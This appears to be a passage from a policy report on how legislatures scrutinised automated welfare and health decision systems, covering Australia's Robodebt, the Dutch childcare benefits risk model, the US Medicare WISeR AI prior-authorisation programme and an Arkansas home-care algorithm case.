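The 2015 budget included the scheme in a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching welfare and tax records. The government presented the package as a way to improve fraud prevention and debt recovery, which few members would oppose. Members could learn from the budget papers how much the government hoped to recover, but not how it would calculate the debts.

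Parliament then removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts through the Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act 2016, which passed with the opposition's support. Members did not vote on averaging, but the change helped the department pursue debts so old that many people no longer had the payslips to disprove them. The Royal Commission later recommended restoring the limit.

Complaints grew after the department moved the process online in 2016. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of the House of Representatives, heard from frightened constituents. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recounts raising the matter that year with ministers and the federal Ombudsman. Senators also questioned officials at estimates hearings, where Senate committees regularly examine government spending. These hearings produce a transcript but no vote on whether a programme should continue,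 and governments seldom disclose their legal advice at them.

The Ombudsman's investigation might have exposed the problem, because Social Services handed over the 2014 legal advice. But the department claimed that the advice no longer applied because Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law. Human Services had paused the system in January to make improvements, and restarted it after this finding. The Royal Commission later found the department's explanation false, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission then found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or the Human Services manager to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

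### The Senate's call to stop, and the government's reply

On 8 February 2017, the Senate asked its community affairs committee to investigate the scheme. The committee took evidence around the country and reported on 21 June. Its first recommendation was to put the scheme on hold until the department had fixed its unfair procedures. It also recommended that specialist staff reassess every debt based on averaging, using accurate records from employers. For future debts, it said the department should use actual fortnightly earnings and take responsibility for proving what people owed.

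The majority, made up of Labor, Greens and independent senators, mainly criticized the scheme's unfairness and did not declare the whole scheme unlawful. But it found that averaging produced a fictional income for each fortnight, and it said that a department claiming a debt must prove it. The scheme ended 29 months later on similar grounds.

The four government senators on the committee disagreed. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reports their argument that the department had already fixed many of the problems and that anyone with a debt could ask for a review. They accepted that the launch had lacked proper planning.

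The government replied on 28 September 2017 and rejected the committee's main conclusions. It said there was "no evidence" to justify a halt and relied on the Ombudsman's report, according to iTnews' *Govt refuses to halt robodebt program*. The government thus used a parliamentary watchdog's mistaken finding to defend itself against a Senate committee. The delay added to the harm. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that most of the people harmed were targeted after early 2017, by which time the Royal Commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

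A second Senate inquiry ran from 2019 to May 2022. Its final report, the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Accountability and justice* (2022), credits parliamentary and other inquiries with helping to improve how the agency communicated with recipients, but most of its conclusions concern what senators could not find out. The committee had asked for ministerial briefings, the dates of any legal advice and the brief that Morrison signed in February 2015. Ministers refused, claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest by revealing Cabinet discussions or confidential legal advice.

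The Senate rejected those reasons and ordered the government to produce documents, but the government kept refusing. In its final report, the committee called for a Royal Commission, which could compel evidence. The government elected in 2022 set one up that August. According to its report, the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, including the brief that senators had failed to get.

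### What ended averaging

In January 2019, Deanna Amato discovered that the government had taken her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. Pro Bono Australia reported that Centrelink claimed she owed $2,754 in student support from 2012 and that its letters had gone to an old address. Centrelink had calculated the debt by spreading her annual income over 26 fortnights. Victoria Legal Aid took her case to the Federal Court to test this method.

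In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on court cases, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. On 19 November, Centrelink told staff in an internal email to stop claiming debts based only on averages, and lawyers started a class action the same day. The following week, the government conceded Amato's case before trial, and Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to.

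The court's orders stated that the available information could not have satisfied a decision-maker that Amato owed the alleged amount. According to the orders, quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the conclusion that she owed it was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

The Senate committee and Amato's lawyers both objected to treating average income as proof of a debt. Ministers could dismiss the committee's findings in a written reply, but to answer Amato they had to defend the method before a judge whose decision would bind them. Their own senior lawyer had advised that they had no good defence for part of the method.

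Litigation was not a reliable safeguard either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a benefit decision, had already rejected averaging in many cases, but each decision dealt with one person's case and the department kept using the method. The Federal Court case came more than three years after the process went online and depended on one person with free legal help. The result mattered to everyone else because of the government's concession. In May 2020, the government promised to repay what it had collected and cancel all debts based on averaging.

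### The money

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion, from about 433,000 people |
| Money it collected | About $751 million, from about 381,000 people |
| First class action settlement, approved in June 2021 | About $112 million |
| Second settlement, agreed in September 2025 and approved in June 2026 | Up to $548.5 million |

The first settlement was paid in addition to the refunds and amounted to interest on the money the government had taken. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to the second settlement before any court ruled on that claim.

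The second settlement includes $475 million in compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or submit evidence of greater losses. People who suffered a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died can also claim if the death was linked to a Robodebt. The Senate committee had heard evidence connecting at least two suicides to the scheme. About 125,000 people had registered by the time the court approved the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so nearly three-quarters of it appears to be money the government was never entitled to collect.

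### Did Parliament simply lack the votes or the information?

A defender of existing parliamentary checks could fairly say that Parliament did see Robodebt. Wilkie raised it in 2016, and within a year of the move online a Senate committee had identified averaging as a fault and recommended a sensible remedy. On this view, the committee did its job, the government used its power to ignore the advice, and no new form of scrutiny would have changed that.

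Members of Parliament noticed the problem but could not force a halt through the House of Representatives, where the government had a majority. If ministers had put the averaging rule in a disallowable instrument, the Senate could have cancelled it alone. The government had no majority there, so it would have needed the votes of senators from small parties, which it might have won. Because no instrument existed, the senators who wanted to stop averaging could only recommend that it end.

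The lack of information is also only part of the explanation. Legal experts had publicly explained why the scheme was unlawful about three years before the government conceded, so senators did not need the 2014 advice to doubt it. They lacked proof that the government's own lawyers had given it the same warning. With that proof in June 2017, the majority could have challenged the Ombudsman's finding, and the four government senators would have found the scheme much harder to defend.

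A bill or instrument would have made the department address the legal question earlier, because it would have had to publish explanatory material. For an instrument, the Senate's scrutiny committee would have asked which section of the Act allowed the department to use averaged income as proof of a debt. Officials might have given a misleading answer, as they did to Cabinet, but it would have been public in 2015, and welfare lawyers could have compared it with the Act.

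A harder objection is that Parliament might have approved averaging. In 2016 it voted to remove the time limit on recovering old debts, and a government promising to save $1.7 billion might have found enough support for averaging too. The method would then have been lawful, and Amato would probably have lost her case. A vote would not have made it accurate or fair. But the bill would have needed a clause allowing the department to assume that a person earned the same amount every fortnight, and any member could have asked what would happen to someone who worked only half the year.

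## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk model that parliament did not know about

In an injustice similar to Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums in childcare benefit. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parliament had debated and passed the law that the authority applied so harshly, but it had no vote on the risk model that helped the authority choose which parents to check. For years, members of parliament could learn almost nothing about the model.

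### Paying first and checking later

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income families. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so even honest parents may have to return some of the money.

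Until 2011, the benefits office's computer system was so limited that the office checked claims only after payment, sometimes five years later, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a 2020 committee report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. In the spring of 2013, the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, told the House that the office would check more claims before paying, and warned that honest applicants might have to wait longer.

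The office started using its risk model that year. The Dutch data protection regulator investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* sets out how the selection worked:

1. The office trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
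3. Each month, the software gave every application a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score.
4. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

The office gave two accounts of the cut-off. In one, staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below it. In the other, they received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The number of checks also depended on how many staff were free. The official who opened a file could not see which indicators had raised its score.

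The model's stated purpose was reasonable. The office's director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes before payment, so that families would not face large repayments at the end of the year.

### Dutch or not Dutch

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Being a foreign national raised the estimated risk, though not enough on its own to cause selection. The May 2018 scorecard had a nine-point difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

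Foreign nationals qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the scorecard had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the office's use of nationality in this way was unnecessary and discriminatory. In 2021 the government replied to Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, because a model that scores people on whether they are Dutch scores them on nationality, even if it ignores which other nationality they hold.

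The office said that it had used the indicator since 2013, but its training records went back only to March 2016. The office removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. It gave this statistical reason for ending a discriminatory practice, and parliament had no part in the change.

A full parliamentary inquiry later reported in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"; Tweede Kamer, 2024) that the model also scored the age of a person's citizen service number. Most Dutch people receive this number as children, so a number issued long after someone's birth suggests that they immigrated. An office could therefore remove nationality from a scorecard and still give immigrants higher risk scores.

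The committee also criticised the office for not testing beforehand whether the indicators predicted errors, and for not correcting for bias in the past checks used to train the model. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 50 people with incorrect claims. If the office checks 400 people in one group and 100 in the other, it will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A model trained on those errors will be trained on four times as many examples from the first group, and will flag more of its members for checking next time.

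Deloitte, the consultancy that developed the model, warned in 2016 that the office did not retrain it regularly and that staff lacked an understanding of risk scores. The office also used a separate selection for applications with a high benefit and a high risk. The inquiry found that the two methods reinforced each other. It published these characteristics of the people whom the second method selected:

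| | Highest-ranked group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Even a fair system would produce some of these differences, because low-income families receive the largest benefits. The government made this point to the House but conceded that it could not rule out bias.

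### A small mistake and a full repayment

The model selected families for checks but did not decide how much they owed. The office could then hold back a selected family's payment and ask for documents. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. If an official found a fault, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract, the office could demand the whole benefit back.

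This was the "all-or-nothing" approach. Suppose a year of childcare costs €20,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it, but the parents pay only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would base the benefit on the €19,500 that the provider received, and the parents would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they had to repay the full €18,000.

The office could also accuse parents of intent or gross negligence, and it did so automatically when people it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000. Those parents lost the right to a payment plan based on their income and had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which came to €750 a month on a debt of €18,000. If they failed, the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who received a demand for €125,000.

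Parliament was partly responsible for the law's rigidity. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the office would have to process benefits like a machine, and exceptions would slow it down. Members of the House considered adding the clause but did not pursue it, and parliament passed the Act without it.

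But the Act did not require an all-or-nothing approach. The benefits office read one section that way and asked the courts to confirm its reading. The country's highest court for these cases supported that reading for years, then abandoned it in October 2019, although the law's text had not changed.

Some of the best-known victims were not selected by the model. From 2013, a special anti-fraud team targeted childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the office stopped payments to all of an agency's parents before investigating any of them individually. The team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores, but it did not use the model to choose its cases. A fairer model would not have protected these families, or kept a parent it selected for good reason from losing a year's benefit over a signature. The model did expose some groups to the harsh rules more often than others.

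The finance ministry also gave officials a reason to look for faults. It provided €25 million a year for extra checks on condition that the office cut mistaken benefit payments by at least as much. Managers worked towards that target until 2019.

### How members found out

Article 68 of the Dutch Constitution requires ministers to give either chamber any information a member requests, unless disclosure would harm the interests of the state. House members Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in government, and Renske Leijten, of the opposition Socialist Party, became known for using this right in the benefits affair.

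Members of parliament initially asked about the anti-fraud team. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their benefit in one of the team's cases. Menno Snel, who became the junior finance minister that October, at first treated the case as isolated. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, had advised in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. The House did not receive the memo until late 2020. By then, pressure from the House had already led Snel to pause the forced collection of debts in similar cases, in November 2019.

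In April 2017, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a tip that the office was recording parents' second nationality and perhaps using nationality to choose whom to check. That July, the tax authority told the regulator in writing that it did neither. Almost two years later, the office's director admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

The Ombudsman began to investigate the risk profiles in February 2018. The benefits office told him that a second nationality or a migration background was not a reason for selection. This was true of second nationality, but until October 2018 the model still scored whether applicants had Dutch nationality. The Ombudsman dropped the investigation that December. Like the Australian Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt, he had to rely on statements from the agency he was investigating.

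In March 2020, the government's internal auditors reported that the model had used nationality. The regulator's report followed on 17 July, and the finance ministry sent it to the House the same day. By then, the nationality indicator had been out of the model for 21 months.

Members of the finance committee submitted written questions about the report on 24 September and received answers on 17 November, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). Omtzigt then raised in committee how some of those questions had been handled. The Ministerie van Financiën replied to his point in its *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021), dated 18 January 2021, three days after the cabinet resigned.

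Members still received late and incorrect information after that. The figures in the table above reached an advisory committee in December 2019 but the House only in December 2021. That same month, ministers told members that the office had not used the model in its anti-fraud investigations. They corrected this in April 2022, explaining that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to the investigators. The office had also agreed in 2018 to supply two risk indicators to SyRI, a separate Dutch fraud detection system.

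Ministers kept some documents from the House, but they were often badly informed themselves. Weekers and his successor Eric Wiebes both testified that they had not known the office was stopping benefits for whole groups of parents.

### What the two committees concluded

The House set up its first committee in July 2020 and gave it until Christmas. The chair named eight members, each from a different party or group, including Leijten (van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). They questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for two weeks in November. The House had asked what ministers and senior officials knew. It had left the risk profiles and its own role out of the assignment, but the committee criticised parliament anyway.

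It concluded that all three branches of the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The tax authority had handled the benefit as a mass process, the administrative courts had upheld a harsh practice that the law did not require, and the cabinet and parliament had passed rules that left too little room for individual circumstances.

The Tweede Kamer's 2020 committee also found that the government had repeatedly given the House late, incomplete or wrong answers, and that in several cases officials had shaped them to suit a legal or political outcome. Dutch law allowed the government to withhold civil servants' personal opinions on policy, and the committee found that officials regularly stretched this exception too far. The ministries' records were so poor that ministers struggled to reconstruct events. The committee itself received documents slowly, and sometimes not in full.

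The second investigation was broader, covering thirty years of anti-fraud policy and the part members of parliament played in it. It reported on 26 February 2024 that the cabinet and parliament had failed, the executive had acted unlawfully and the courts had not protected people. The highest court had overturned every lower-court ruling that departed from the all-or-nothing reading of the Act. In 2019 the same court reached the opposite view under the same Act, so the inquiry concluded that the law had always allowed a milder reading.

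The committee found that a majority in parliament had approved poor laws and failed to fix them, and that members had pushed for a tougher line on fraud. Their scrutiny had made a difference only late.

The inquiry had exceptional powers, including the legal power to demand documents, but it still could not reconstruct how the model worked. The finance ministry supplied scorecards for 2014 to 2019 and training data for only 2014 and 2019. It did not supply the model itself, its inputs or the results of its runs. Committees that examine a legal instrument can at least read the rule itself, but the inquiry could not establish what rule the model had applied.

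### Would knowing have made a difference?

Members of parliament might have welcomed the model in 2013. The House wanted tougher action after the Bulgarian fraud, and ministers could have presented risk scoring as a way to avoid checking most families. The inquiry accepted that risk-based checks can work if officials test the indicators and check some claims at random.

But members did react when they could see that an anti-fraud measure was hurting many people. Weekers resigned in early 2014 after a long debate about a rule requiring each applicant to use a single bank account, which had badly delayed payments. The nationality indicator would also have been easier to attack than the policy of strict checks. With only a list of the indicators, a member who supported the rest of the policy could have objected that lawful residence mattered under the law but not in the scorecard.

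### What has changed

Parliament amended the benefits Act in 2020 so that officials could reduce a repayment when the full amount would be disproportionate. In January 2021, the cabinet promised to publish the documents behind ministers' decisions, and ministers now send parliament many of the advice notes they receive. This should make it harder to hide a warning like Palmen's. Amnesty International pointed out that the cabinet's plans did not cover algorithms, although a motion by a member of parliament had prompted work on a public register of them.

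The 2024 inquiry warned that the same patterns persisted and that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. The outgoing cabinet left the substantive reply to its successor. In October, the opposition member Stultiens asked the prime minister why it was taking so long (*Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, 2024). The substantive reply, *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024), reached the House on 5 December, more than nine months after the inquiry had reported.

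## WISeR: an American Medicare programme not submitted to Congress

On 1 July 2025, six months before the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) Model began, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department, published a notice about it. Companies would use AI to review requests for selected treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Members of the US Congress could therefore read about the model before it began, which Dutch members of parliament could not do with the tax authority's risk model.

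CMS did not submit the notice to Congress as a rule, so Congress's period for cancelling it never began. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), its decision B-337994, that CMS should have done so. By then the programme had been running for about four months.

### Asking before treating

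In traditional Medicare, doctors and hospitals usually treat the patient first, then send a claim to a regional contractor, a private insurer that processes and pays claims for the government. In 2016 GAO reported that reviewers examined the records behind fewer than 1% of claims. Private insurers that offer an alternative form of Medicare rely far more on prior authorisation, which requires the provider to get approval before treating the patient. WISeR is one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in the history of traditional Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

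The programme covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031, with a different company in each state. CMS argues that some of these treatments are wasteful or fraudulent and that unnecessary procedures harm patients. A provider in the six states can take one of three routes:

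1. Send a request, with supporting documents, to the company before treating the patient.
2. Send the same request to the regional contractor, which passes it to the company.
3. Treat the patient without asking and then submit a claim. The regional contractor flags the claim, and the company asks for the medical records and reviews them before Medicare pays.

On the first two routes, the company either provisionally approves the request or refuses it. If the company approves, the regional contractor will generally pay the claim. After a refusal, the provider can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician, but the regional contractor will deny the claim if the provider treats the patient without approval. On the third route, the provider has already spent money on the treatment when the review starts. Providers can appeal against a denied claim on any route.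 CMS requires a licensed clinician to make each final refusal, so software does not refuse requests alone.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company therefore earns nothing by approving a request. CMS reimburses regional contractors, by contrast, for the cost of their reviews. CMS did include some protections for patients. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay.

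### How a rule reaches Congress

The Congressional Review Act bars a new rule from taking effect until the agency has sent it to both chambers and GAO, along with a short statement about it and its proposed starting date. The Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions. This is the broad definition behind Citron's argument, an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and it also covers statements describing how an agency is organised and how it works. Congress excluded three kinds of rule from review:

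- rules of particular applicability, which address specific, identified people or organisations
- rules on agency management or personnel, such as staff pay
- rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency

For other rules, the Act provides a fast track in the Senate. Thirty senators can force a disapproval resolution out of committee, and a simple majority can then take it up and pass it. Opponents cannot use the filibuster, the unlimited debate that normally means supporters need 60 votes. The fast track lasts for 60 days on which the Senate sits.

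An agency does not submit a document to Congress if it does not consider the document a rule. Members can then ask GAO for an opinion. If GAO decides that the document is a rule, the Senate treats the printing of that opinion in the Congressional Record as a substitute for the missing submission. But the opinion does not suspend the rule, and the Act largely prevents courts from reviewing such disputes. CMS could therefore keep WISeR running even if GAO found against it.

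### "Guidance" that was a rule

Four Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Patty Murray, Richard Blumenthal and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to GAO on 18 December 2025, two weeks before the programme was due to start. The health department replied to GAO's questions in February. It said that the notice was a guidance document and that the Act did not apply to guidance. The department also said that it had informally told some members' offices and committees about the programme.

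GAO applied the definition of a rule regardless of the label. The notice was an agency statement because the head of CMS had approved it and CMS had published it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. It concerned the future because CMS published it in July for a programme starting in January. It put new policy into effect by requiring providers to accept one form of review or the other, handing the reviews to companies and setting a new way of paying those companies. CMS had also used the notice to waive legal provisions that might have limited its power to make these changes.

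A document that meets the definition is a rule whether or not it is also guidance. GAO had rejected the same argument from the same department in 2012, over a memorandum inviting states to seek waivers from the rules of a welfare programme. It had also found that the Act's sponsors listed guidance documents among their examples of rules. The informal messages to members' offices did not meet the Act's reporting requirements.

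GAO then considered the exceptions. The notice named no particular provider and applied to everyone who offered the selected services in the six states, so it was a general rule despite its limited area. It also did not concern internal management, because it changed how outside doctors and hospitals dealt with Medicare.

### When a change of procedure can change the result

The third exception gave the department its best argument. CMS had said in the notice that WISeR would "not change any medical necessity or documentation requirements". Providers would submit the same information as before, but earlier. GAO agreed that the notice set out a procedure, but it had held in earlier decisions that a procedural change substantially affects outsiders if it could alter the outcome of their cases, even if the agency's criteria stay the same.

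WISeR changed who decides, because the regional contractor still issues the approval or denial but must follow the company's finding. GAO relied on a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court examined another Medicare instruction, which stopped some home health agencies from sending claims to the department instead of an intermediary. The court held that losing the right to deal directly with the department substantially affected those agencies.

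GAO added that the companies' methods and pay could affect which claims succeed. The American Medical Association had warned CMS that poor training data could produce wrongful denials, and that companies that benefit financially from denials might refuse necessary care.

A change in review procedure can greatly increase denials even when the criteria stay the same. Suppose providers in one state submit 10,000 claims a year for an injection, and 500 of the claims lack a document that Medicare has always required. A regional contractor that checks 1% of claims at random would find about five of them, while a company that checks every claim would find all 500, so denials would rise a hundredfold. CMS could fairly reply that Medicare should not have paid any of the 500, but that is an argument for the policy, and GAO had to decide only whether Congress should have received the rule before it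 took effect.

The department also called the programme voluntary. It was voluntary for the companies, but GAO found that providers had to either seek approval first or face a review afterwards.

GAO acknowledged that nobody yet knew how WISeR would affect decisions and that the clinician's review might reduce mistakes. It considered possible effects because an agency has to submit a rule before its actual effects are known. The weakness of this test is its breadth, since almost any change to how an office handles its files could alter somebody's result. GAO's answer rests partly on the Act's history, including a supporter's statement to the House in 1996 that the exception should be read narrowly, in favour of outsiders who could show more than a trivial effect.

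The decision is also a limited precedent on AI, because the use of AI was only one of several changes. The transfer of decisions to companies might have led GAO to the same conclusion without it. If CMS had announced only that its regional contractors would start using AI, with the same staff and the same pay, GAO would have faced a harder question.

### The votes in Congress

Wyden introduced a disapproval resolution in the Senate on 20 May 2026, and the Democrats Suzan DelBene and Greg Landsman introduced one in the House. On 16 July Wyden moved to take up the Senate resolution at 1:00 p.m., and voting began at 1:24 (Senate Press Gallery, 2026). In between, Wyden and Murray spoke in favour and the Republican Mike Crapo spoke against. The debate lasted about as long as the House of Commons usually spends on an affirmative instrument. The Senate refused to proceed by 50 votes to 46, on party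 lines. Three Republicans and one Democrat did not vote, so full attendance would not have changed the result.

On 9 June, by contrast, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which writes the yearly spending bills, had unanimously backed a ban on using federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. Becker's *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot* reports that the committee said such proposals needed "robust congressional oversight". The committee also asked CMS to explain in a later budget document how it had chosen the states and how the programme was affecting patients.

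Members had added the ban through a package of amendments from the subcommittee's Republican chairman. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026) describes the package as "technical, bipartisan changes" and does not mention WISeR.

The two votes may differ because Republicans faced a different choice in each. In committee, they could object quietly to one programme inside a bill worth $189 billion. In the Senate, Democrats were asking them to vote publicly against the Trump administration on a separate resolution. An earlier unanimous committee vote had also had little consequence. Frankel, DelBene and Pocan (2026) recalled in a letter that the committee had unanimously adopted a similar ban in September 2025, with the chairman's support. Congress left it out of that year's final spending law.

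### What has come out since

Members of Congress had been asking CMS about WISeR since July 2025. A letter from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Lloyd Doggett and 40 other House members led CMS to publish answers to common questions. Eighteen Senate Democrats asked in September why the agency had not consulted the public on a draft rule and how it planned to use AI. They had received no reply by the following May, according to the Senate Finance Committee's background paper supporting Wyden's resolution, *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026). In June 2026, Democrats wrote again to ask for data.

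The most revealing documents came from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, brought against CMS in March 2026 under freedom-of-information law. The foundation published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 further pages on 27 October. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the September pages show widespread delays and denials of care.

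Hanson describes letters in the October records that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In early February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients. CMS questioned the Washington company's pattern of denials, and threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio company because its online portal was late. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

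The letters cover only the first three months. They show that CMS was supervising its contractors, but they do not prove that patients lost care they needed. The best public evidence on delay is an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The sample is small, and the association represents the hospitals that have to do the extra paperwork.

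The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals. Private Medicare insurers often approve more than 90%. These are early results from one state, and insurers' rates vary with the service, so the gap doesn't prove that the company was too strict. But a refusal that the company later reverses still delays treatment. The Finance Committee paper argues that some companies met their three-day deadline by issuing a first denial that forced the provider to apply again.

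CMS has made only one concession so far. In April 2026, it postponed including deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure. The House's spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop the programme. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but the president could still veto a repeal. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

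### Would an unannounced tool count?

CMS had to make WISeR public because providers needed to know where to send their requests. An agency that uses a risk model to pick claims for checking needs no cooperation from outsiders and might publish nothing. If CMS instructed its regional contractors to use such a model to choose which 1% of claims to review, GAO could not point to a signed notice in the Federal Register and would have to find an "agency statement" elsewhere.

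The definition does not mention publication, and GAO has already applied it to a memorandum and to interim guidance. A contract, a technical specification or an email approving the model's threshold might therefore qualify. Under Citron's broader argument, the agency's consistent practice would itself be the rule, whatever its officials wrote down. But GAO would still have to identify a statement, and retraining a model can change whose claims it selects without any official making one.

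The third exception would cause more trouble, because choosing whom to check looks like ordinary agency procedure. A federal appeals court took that view in 1984 of the workplace safety agency's plan for selecting firms to inspect. GAO could answer that selection changes outcomes, because claims that nobody checks are generally paid. But it would lack the strongest facts in the WISeR decision, because the contractors deciding the claims and their pay would not change.

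Members would also have to hear about the tool before they could ask GAO about it. Once they asked, GAO could demand an explanation from the agency, as it did with WISeR. Agencies' published inventories of AI uses might name the tool, but a member would need to know what it did to argue that it was a rule.

### Arkansas: an algorithm that the courts treated as a rule

A case from Arkansas shows that judges can treat an algorithm as a rule even if the agency never presented it as one. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help older and disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours. The Department of Human Services then replaced that judgement with an algorithm, which used questionnaire answers entered by nurses to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Many people lost hours although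 their health had not improved.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and other recipients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. They argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without the public notice that state law requires for a rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (November 2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected their hours. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not followed the rulemaking law and barred it from using the algorithm until it did.

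Unlike Congress, the Arkansas legislature has committees that routinely review agency rules. Voters amended the state constitution in 2014 so that the legislature could require committee approval before a rule takes effect, and a 2015 law imposed that requirement. The committees' part in the home-care case is less well documented than that of the courts, which stopped the algorithm. After Griffen's ruling, the department reissued the method as an emergency rule, which avoids the usual notice period. A legislative subcommittee appears to have approved the rule within days, and Griffen then blocked it too.

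The agency's original failure to give proper notice would have hampered the committees as well as the public, because members cannot question a method if the agency has not made clear that it is adopting one. In May 2018, committee members knew that software was setting people's hours, and a judge had just found fault with how the department introduced it. Their apparent approval suggests that sending an algorithm to a committee does not guarantee close scrutiny, especially under an emergency timetable.

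People affected by WISeR would find it harder to bring a court challenge like Ledgerwood's. CMS set up the programme under a section of the Social Security Act that lets the health secretary test new ways of paying for care and waive other legal requirements. In the same section, Congress barred courts from reviewing the scope, duration and design of these tests.

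## SyRI: a Dutch risk-scoring law passed without debate

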